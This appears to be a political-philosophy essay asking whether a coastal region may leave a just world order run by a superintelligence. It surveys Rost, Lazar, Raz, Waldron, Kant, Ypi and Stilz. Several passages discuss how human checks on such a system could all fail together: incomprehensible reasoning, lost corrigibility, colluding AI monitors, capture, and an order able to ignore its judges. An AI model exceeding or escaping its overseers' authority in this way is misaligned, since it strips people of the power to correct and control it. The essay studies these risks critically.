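Rost thinks the superintelligence he describes would fail four of these because of the gap in ability itself, even if it sincerely tried to do its job. Better institutions might fix the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, but he thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, need new political theory. The superintelligence would also have trouble with accountability and corrigibility, though technical progress might help with those.

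His explanation is that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough likeness between the minds of rulers and ruled. For example, legislators with a few economists on their staff can see whether a central bank is keeping inflation on target, question its head and appoint somebody else. If the bank is secretive, they can still replace its leaders, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. But every check relies on the overseers' ability to judge the bank's work. With a superintelligence they might lose that ability, and then all the checks would fail together.

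Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people could understand if it were disclosed, from incomprehensible reasoning, which they could not follow even with full access to it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to sentence people with the help of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limits. COMPAS was opaque because its developer kept the method secret, but people could have understood the simple statistical model it used. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because a superintelligence that kept to thoughts humans could follow would lose its advantage.

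That last step doesn't seem to follow, because a ruler can find an answer by a method nobody understands and still defend it with reasons anybody can check. It might take a superintelligence to divide the fishing grounds so that no skipper would rather have another's share, but the skippers can check the result by comparing the shares. Kant's war tax is similar, since taxpayers who can't judge whether the war is necessary can still see whether the landowner next door is paying. The problem remains for decisions that people can assess only by trusting a forecast. If the order doubled the coast's taxes to prevent a famine in sixty years, people might never find out whether the famine had been likely.

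Non-domination is a harder condition for such an order to meet. A superintelligence that could overpower every human institution would have the power to interfere with people even if it never used it, and a legal right to switch it off would be useless if people couldn't exercise it. This standard comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and it is disputed whether freedom requires so much. Lazar thinks eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and prefers to protect people against the *risk* of wrongful interference. On his view, very reliable restraints would count in the machine's favour.

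Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by choosing democratic and republican standards. He replies that the same standards give varied results for human institutions, since central banks largely satisfy accountability while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could meet them. His better reply is to state the standards openly and ask, for each failure, whether the machine or the theory is at fault. A defender of the order can then deny that justice requires non-domination or reasons that everyone can assess, but she has to say what justice does require.

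Even an order that started with proper authority might come to exceed it. Rost describes how lawmakers could hand over one task after another because the machine does each one better. The coast's council might give up harbour safety, then the fishery and then the courts, by a proper vote each time. An emergency could speed this up. Rome gave its dictators full power in emergencies, for six months at most. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he had to go on living among Romans, who could have punished him for staying in office.

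### The most favourable view

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" offers the best case for a machine's legitimate authority. As Rost explains it, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at acting on the reasons they already have, even if they don't understand how it arrives at those directives. If the shipowner loses fewer ships when she follows the order's storm warnings than when she trusts her own judgement, she should follow the warnings. The same might be true of justice, since she already has a duty to give other people their due and the machine could tell her what that is.

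But Rost adds that on Raz's view people must be able to judge the authority's record for themselves. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also influence the measures by which people judged it, and they might need another superintelligence to tell them whether a measure was still reliable. These problems matter less for shipwrecks, which are easy to count, than for a claim to have made the world fairer.

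In any case, the service conception doesn't give the shipowner much reason to stay. On that conception, she should follow the order where its judgement is better than hers, but she could follow its storm warnings just as well from an independent coast.

### What the order would have to explain

Lazar argues that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that their rulers have the right to rule and are following proper procedures. In one of his examples, a town secretly uses a computer to choose 100 special litter constables at random, and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a resident to pick up some litter that he didn't drop. The town meant to give her authority, but neither he nor a passer-by can tell her from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to authorise her.

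A superintelligence could meet this requirement more easily than Rost's test of comprehensible reasoning, because people wouldn't need to understand how it worked inside. They would need to know what rules it applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who authorised it. Lazar gives the example of Robodebt, an automated system in Australia that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. People could see what was wrong without studying the software in detail.

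One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that doctors can test treatments in clinical trials, and that patients usually have reason to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. Governments often can't run such tests. If a judge detains a defendant before trial because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

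Explanation also matters to Lazar because a community should understand what its rulers do in its name. He imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do very well. This person is less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. The residents of a coast who prospered under decisions they couldn't understand would be in a similar position.

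### Does the duty bind people who cannot tell?

Suppose the order has just outcomes, fair procedures and proper authority, but the people on the coast can't tell. One could say they still have a duty to support it but are excused if they don't, as a driver is excused for speeding when the speed limit sign has fallen down. The argument against leaving would then show that they do wrong by leaving, though nobody could blame them for it.

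Waldron seems to ask for more than this. In his example of the institute for the homeless, the duty to pay might begin "as soon as we became aware" of the institute and of the true nature of the problem. He doesn't discuss a government whose justice nobody can recognise, but it is hard to see how a duty could guide people who cannot find out that they have it.

Lazar holds the even stricter view that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. If he is right, an order whose justice nobody could recognise would not be fully just, and premise B would be false. His view is plausible for procedures, since a hearing is not much use to someone who can't tell whether anybody listened. It is less plausible for outcomes, because an heir who gets her fair share of an estate has it even if she can't read the accounts.

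People can't check everything an ordinary government does either. Few shipyard workers could audit a central bank, but they can rely on economists, journalists and rival politicians, some of whom would be glad to expose a fraud. Perhaps no human could check a superintelligence for them in this way. Rost suggests using several superintelligent systems with different aims to check one another. That would help if people had good reason to think the systems weren't colluding against them.

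They would also have to keep checking. In the comments on an essay in Forethought's newsletter, its author says that people should hand decisions over to AI only if they have guarantees of its moral judgement. One reader replies that it is difficult to verify an AI's alignment once and for all. Another fears that anyone who gained control of a ruling AI would capture every institution at once. These remarks are not worked-out arguments, but the danger of capture is a good reason to repeat the checks.

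How sure people need to be that the order is just probably depends on what it requires of them. Someone who thinks it is likely to be just shouldn't bribe its judges, because she might wrong everyone who relies on them, and she loses nothing she is entitled to by not bribing them. Ines and Karl should accept its verdict on the stream, since they need a verdict and have no better court. But a duty never to leave demands much more, because if the order later turned out to be unjust, the people who had stayed might not get another chance to go.

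So before telling the coast that leaving is wrong, the order would have to show the coast's own lawyers and accountants the rules and evidence behind its decisions and let them publish what they found.

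## What changes when only one just order exists?

Suppose the coast's lawyers and accountants examine the order's records and agree that it is just. In a world of many states, people who leave one just state can usually join another, but the people of the coast would have no other to join. Waldron, Kant and Stilz all wrote about a world of many states, so applying their theories to a world with one government goes beyond what they argued.

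### Everyone is an insider

Waldron treats the limits on who is covered by a principle of justice as temporary, because people should extend their settlements to others as their dealings spread. A world order would complete this process, so Calvin, who is left out in Waldron's cake example, would now be included in the division.

Since the order would exist to settle everybody's claims, everybody would be an insider. The people of the coast and the 40,000 households would all have an insider's full duties, including the duty to accept the order's supervision. The French officials in the *Rainbow Warrior* affair only had to avoid undermining New Zealand's courts, but under a single order, anyone who could bribe a judge would also have a duty to obey that judge. The only outsiders would be unusual cases, such as Bostrom's independent space colonies.

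Secession would create outsiders again. The people of the coast would no longer have to accept the order's supervision, and billions of people elsewhere would have to leave the coast's courts alone.

The order would easily pass Waldron's tests for a government. It would be effective, because nobody could stop it from enforcing its decisions. It would also be legitimate in his sense, because people need only a reason to recognise it rather than a rival, and it has no rival. But Waldron meant the legitimacy test for choosing between organisations, and an organisation without competitors passes it automatically. Passing it settles whose courts people should obey now, but not whether they would have preferred different ones.

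By Waldron's definitions, premise C is true of everyone on Earth. The particularity problem no longer arises in its usual form, which is the question of why someone should support this just state and not another existing one.

A world order would also remove a related problem that Huber describes. Two people set up common institutions and claim a territory that includes a mountain range. A third person, who loves climbing there, must now obey their laws whenever she is on the mountain, though she has no part in making them. Huber thinks that the two owe her a justification and that Kantian theories can't supply one for any particular border. Under a world order, the climber would belong to the institutions that govern every mountain. If the coast left the order, everyone else would have to obey laws they had no part in making whenever they visited its beaches.

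Instead of the old question, people can ask why they should support this order rather than one they could found, and why there should be only one order at all.

### When only one insurer is left

If every car insurer but one closed down, drivers would have to buy their cover from the one that remained, even though the law would still require only that they have *some* insurer. Similarly, a duty to live under some just government seems to become a duty to live under a particular one if it is the only one that exists.

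This is a good argument against people who want to stop obeying the order today. The shipowner's position also changes, because she can no longer fulfil her duty by moving abroad and obeying the courts there. Kant's right to emigrate would be useless to her. If Reinhardt is right that the freedom to leave is part of what makes the relation between state and subject a legal one, an order that covers the whole Earth has a defect that no ordinary state has.

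But the drivers could also start their own insurance company. Likewise, a government that the coast is able to found counts as an alternative even though it doesn't exist yet. If the coast already has a competent council and local courts, it could open the remaining courts in stages while the order's courts stayed open. The duty to live under some just government would then require the coast to stay only until the new government was ready.

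Whether the order can appeal to the lack of alternatives also depends on why there are none. Suppose the last insurer has no competitors because it persuaded the legislature to ban new ones. Drivers should still renew their policies, since an uninsured driver who hits a cyclist may be unable to pay for the cyclist's treatment. But the insurer can't defend the ban by pointing out that drivers have no other insurer. Similarly, an order that dissolves every regional council as soon as the council governs well can't cite the lack of local institutions as a reason for the coast to stay. It would be fairer to ask what institutions the coast could build if the order didn't obstruct it.

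The order might have good reason to ban the building of a second superintelligence, much as states ban private armies, because it could start an arms race or its builders could be careless. Those risks would not justify a ban on new courts and parliaments, which people have run for centuries without any superintelligence. An independent coast could agree not to build one and let the order's inspectors check.

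The lack of alternatives can even be a reason to found one. In a world of 200 states, one more just state makes little difference to people who may someday need to flee. If there is only one order, a second would give everyone a place to go if the first became unjust, and something to compare it with in the meantime. Rawls's natural duty includes helping to create just arrangements, but he was presumably thinking of places that lack them, so it is hard to argue that the coast has a duty to secede. Still, someone who cares about justice in the long run could reasonably want a second just government if the two were unlikely to fight.

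### Waldron's footnote about Bangladesh

In a footnote, Waldron discusses a Bangladeshi who wants to change the range of a principle and interferes with New Zealand's institutions to bring about a just scheme for both countries. Waldron excuses him because the New Zealanders' local principle gives them claims of justice only against one another, not against people whose interests it neglects.

The exception is narrow. It doesn't cover interference that doesn't bring the wider scheme closer, such as bribing a judge in Wellington out of spite. It also doesn't cover the French, because Waldron assumes that both they and the New Zealanders are better off under their separate principles than under any just principle covering both.

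The coast's residents want the opposite change, a principle that covers fewer people. Waldron doesn't discuss this case, but his reason for excusing the Bangladeshi doesn't apply to it. The order already balances the residents' claims against those of a poor farmer in the hills. If they withdraw and stop paying taxes that support him, he loses something he could claim from them as a matter of justice. The New Zealanders had no such claim against the Bangladeshi.

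Waldron widens principles because people's dealings with one another have spread, and drawing a border does not reverse this. That makes it hard for the coast to reply that the farmer's claim ends at the new border. If the coast still trades with the farmer's region and affects his climate, it can't exclude him from its idea of justice merely by calling him a foreigner.

But Waldron's assumption about France suggests that two peoples may each keep a narrower principle if neither would do better under a common one. So the coast would have a stronger case if its departure left nobody worse off than justice allows. A region that receives more from the order than it pays could easily meet this condition. The coast, which pays more than it receives, might have to keep paying whatever part of the difference the poor are entitled to. A treaty could provide for this, though it would be an odd kind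 of independence, and the coast and the order would need someone to settle their disputes about the amount.

### Why Kant won't force states to unite

Someone is needed to settle such disputes, so why should there be more than one order? Kant's case for the state seems to justify a world state too. As Miller observes, people deal with one another across any border, and a state that claims land restricts outsiders much as Ines's fence restricts Karl. If Ines may force Karl to accept a common court, it seems one country may force another to do the same.

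Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that Kant held roughly this view in the 1780s and later gave it up. She reads an essay of 1784 as proposing a federation with power to compel its members, but Katz (2018) argues in *Kant's 'Bund'* that even there Kant meant a voluntary one. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant writes that reason requires states to give up their "wild (lawless) freedom" and form a growing state of states that would eventually include every people. But because states do not want this, he recommends a league without power to enforce its decisions. Many readers think he is inconsistent, since he attacks people who say that something is right in theory but useless in practice.

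Kleingeld defends Kant by pointing out that a weak country, unlike Ines and Karl, may already have courts and an elected parliament, which a forced union could destroy. As Kant puts it, states have "outgrown the coercion of others".

This can't be only a point about risk, because then a group of just countries could force a tyranny to join whenever its people would be better off. Kleingeld thinks Kant would forbid forcing it to join in that case too. The tyrant's subjects may want to get rid of him without wanting to join that particular union, and foreigners who decide for them treat them paternalistically. She contrasts Kant's view with the philosopher Thomas Carson's. He thinks the great powers, or the nuclear powers, could agree on a world government and compel everyone else to join.

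On Kleingeld's reading, Kant still wants a world federation, but one that countries join freely. The league would come first, as a kind of congress where states bring their complaints for arbitration. With fewer wars, they could spend more on education and political reform, and their peoples might gradually come to agree on principles of justice. At one point Kant expected this to take thousands of years.

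The writer Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that states keep a voluntary treaty only as long as none of them has both the will and the power to break it. Kleingeld answers that a league can prevent some wars and shorten others without preventing them all. This is a fair defence of leagues between countries of similar strength, but it would reassure the coast much less, because a league between its two million people and a superintelligence would last only as long as the superintelligence kept its word.

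### May members of a world republic leave?

Kant's preference for voluntary entry seems to help the coast. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members may leave Kant's league whenever they like, while the world republic, which he holds up as the ideal, would be indissoluble. It also cites a hint in the *Doctrine of Right* that states might go to war to bring about a more lawful condition, which would suggest that states could force others to join. Scholars still disagree about which kind of union Kant finally preferred. Caranti, in *The Kantian Federation*, looks for a model that would secure peace without eroding states' sovereignty too much.

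If the order counts as a world republic, and the coast's old country joined it freely, Kant's ideal gives the coast no right to leave on its own. If other countries forced that country to join, they did wrong on Kleingeld's reading. Even then, the people of the coast would probably have to obey the order, because Kant holds that subjects must obey the existing power whatever its origin.

It is harder to explain why voluntary entry should matter so much if voluntary exit doesn't matter at all. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant objects that foreigners may not decide for a people whether to live under a common authority. But a child born on the coast fifty years after the union hasn't decided either. A Kantian can answer that the coast is a region, not a people with its own state, and that secession would remove a common court, while refusing to join removes nothing. The argument about the court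 is good as long as the coast and its neighbours would have no other way to settle their disputes, but it is weaker if the coast agrees to binding arbitration.

### The "soulless despotism"

Kant also gives a reason to fear a single world government. If one power absorbed all the others, its laws would lose their force as its territory grew, and the result would be a "soulless despotism". Miller takes this as a clear rejection of a global state. Kleingeld thinks Kant is objecting only to a "universal monarchy", in which one state absorbs the rest, and not to a federation whose members keep their own laws. She notes that he mentions the United States, whose members had given up their external sovereignty, without strongly criticising it. Her reading is more plausible, because in the same work Kant says that reason demands a state of states.

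A superintelligent order would look like a universal monarchy if the superintelligence governed every person directly, however justly it ruled. The order would be closer to a world republic if countries kept their own parliaments and courts and the superintelligence only enforced the law between them.

Part of Kant's fear seems out of date. In his time, officials in a distant capital might take weeks to hear about two farmers' quarrel over a stream. A superintelligence could examine the old maps and question both farmers the same afternoon. Kant also thought a union of all states would be too large to protect its members, which is one reason he doubted perpetual peace was fully attainable. A superintelligence might remove that obstacle too.

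A single superintelligent order would worsen another of Kant's worries. In *Perpetual Peace*, he wants peace to come from a balance between powers "through their most vigorous competition", not from weakening them all. He expected differences of language and religion to keep peoples apart until they had learned to agree on principles. Under the order, no power could balance the machine. Better administration doesn't help with this, because a more capable machine is harder to balance.

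### Ypi's provisional borders

Ypi (2014), in *A Permissive Theory of Territorial Rights*, takes the demand for a global authority further. She begins with environmental activists who refuse to fly. They get an invitation to a meeting that could reduce air travel, but they can reach it only by plane. They may break their rule because doing so serves its purpose, but the permission lapses when another way of travelling becomes available.

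Ypi thinks states hold their territory by a similar permission. A state's citizens may have made fair laws among themselves, but they have closed off part of the Earth to everyone else, including people not yet born, without asking them. They may keep the land for now only if they are committed to creating a global authority that can settle claims to land fairly. Like Kleingeld's Kant, Ypi allows states to invite other states to join that authority, but not to force them.

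Ypi suggests that this authority might settle disputes about secession, as well as migration and natural resources. The order might be such an authority if it gave all the world's inhabitants a say, as she requires. In that case the coast could not settle its claim to the land by its own vote, but it could bring the claim to the order, which would have to consider it. Ypi's theory does not suggest that the order must always refuse.

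The order would have a conflict of interest in judging a case about its own territory. It could reduce this problem by letting a panel from other regions decide. Panel members from places that don't depend on the coast's taxes would have little to gain either way, since the coast's departure would cost each of them less than a dollar a year. The coast could also leave the order's government but still accept the panel's decisions about borders, and so honour the commitment that Ypi asks of every state.

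Huber objects that Ypi doesn't say what efforts towards a global authority are enough, or what difference it makes in practice that a border is only permitted. Her view can be read moderately, so that existing borders stay where they are, or radically, so that states exist only to prepare for their own abolition. Huber rejects the radical conclusion. He thinks states that give people public law are already a moral achievement, and he doubts that democratic practices that developed within nations would work for the whole world.

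This is a sensible reason not to build a world state hastily, but once a just world order exists, the same reason seems to favour keeping it. Huber also says that Kant starts from the institutions in which people find themselves, rather than by dividing up an empty Earth. For people born under the order, those institutions would be the order's own. But the public law that Huber values could continue if the coast left. His point is a strong reason not to destroy the order's courts, but a much weaker reason not to hand some of them over in working condition.

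### What supports having several states?

Stilz offers the most developed defence of a world of many states. She relies on people's interests in staying where they live, in basic justice and in governing themselves. De Schutter (2021), reviewing her book *Territorial Sovereignty* under the same title, argues that most of this defence would be compatible with a world state.

The interest in staying where one lives doesn't require separate states. Stilz says that if Alaska became independent, it should still admit Americans who have family or work there. De Schutter replies that if admission is enough to protect these people's interest, they don't need a state to protect it. People with relatives overseas or holy places in other countries might do better under a world state. Basic justice doesn't require separate states either, because a world state could protect everyone's rights.

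The remaining argument for separate states is self-determination. Stilz argues that a world state would lack its people's authorisation, and De Schutter finds this persuasive but contingent. If people everywhere came to want a single political community, her case for many states would no longer hold. It could also fail while they still objected, because she lets basic justice override self-determination when justice can't be secured any other way. If separate states could not stop climate change or meet everyone's basic needs, people might have to accept a world state that they didn't want.

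De Schutter is right that the case is contingent, but that doesn't seem to be a defect. If people's acceptance helps give a government the right to rule, then whether the world should have one government ought to depend partly on what people accept. The answer could also differ from place to place. Most of the eight billion might accept the order while people on the coast did not, and the majority can't authorise it on their behalf.

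The exception for basic justice matters more to the coast. The order could use this exception to keep control of the climate and epidemics, where one region's failure can harm everyone, but would have trouble using it to keep control of the coast's schools. Waldron's definition of a territory leads to a similar division. The area within which people have to settle conflicts over the atmosphere is the whole Earth, but for the stream between Ines and Karl it may be only a valley.

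### Could the coast govern itself inside the order?

If only some matters need a single authority, the coast could stay under the order for those and govern itself in the rest. Waldron's principle of proximity gives a rough guide to which matters are local. *Putting proximity in its place* argues that nearness can help decide how an existing state should organise itself internally, though it can't settle the state's borders.

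Suppose the coast runs its own schools, police, property law and local courts. The order remains responsible for the climate, epidemics, dangerous AI and disputes between regions, and collects enough tax to support the poor everywhere. The people of the coast would still do their part in a just world order. The farmer in the hills would keep his support, and the 600,000 people who voted to stay could still appeal to the order's courts in some cases. It is hard to find a duty of justice that the coast would breach.

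It is less certain that the arrangement would satisfy the coast's claim to govern itself. Stilz would probably accept it for a region where 30% want to stay, but Wellman would still allow independence. If nearly everyone on the coast came to want independence, the order's strongest objection would be about the shared matters, which a treaty might deal with.

Somebody has to decide which powers belong to the coast, so Kant's question about who has the last word applies here too. Federations manage this problem by dividing powers in a constitution and letting a court interpret it. Kleingeld reports that Kant's critics have long argued, similarly, that a state of states could take over its members' external relations and leave their internal affairs to them. The constitution could require the coast's consent to any change in its powers, and other regions could appoint the judges. Regions with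 powers of their own would have a reason to object if the order took away the coast's.

A superintelligence that could overpower all the regions together could still ignore the judges, so the guarantee of autonomy would depend on the same continuing checks that people need in order to know that the order is just. The coast could make its autonomy somewhat safer by keeping its own power plants and court records, so that the order could not close the coast's courts by cutting off their electricity or records.

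A single order also has a reason to let regions differ even if none of them wants independence. At present, people who dislike their country's rules can sometimes move to a country with different ones. The order would take this choice away from everyone, but could restore part of it by letting regions adopt different laws and letting people move between them. Though still unable to leave the order, the shipowner could then sail to a region with different taxes, and the scattered households could gather in a district that agreed to receive them.

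If the coast received secure autonomy of this kind, the order would have a fairly strong case for refusing it a separate state, even if a 70% majority still wanted one. The majority would already control most of what affects only the coast, while independence would take a government away from 600,000 people who accept it. Suppose instead that the order refused autonomy and also stopped the coast from preparing its own government. The coast's people would still have to obey the order's courts for now, because their neighbours would have no other courts, but the order could not treat this temporary duty as proof that they must remain under it for ever.
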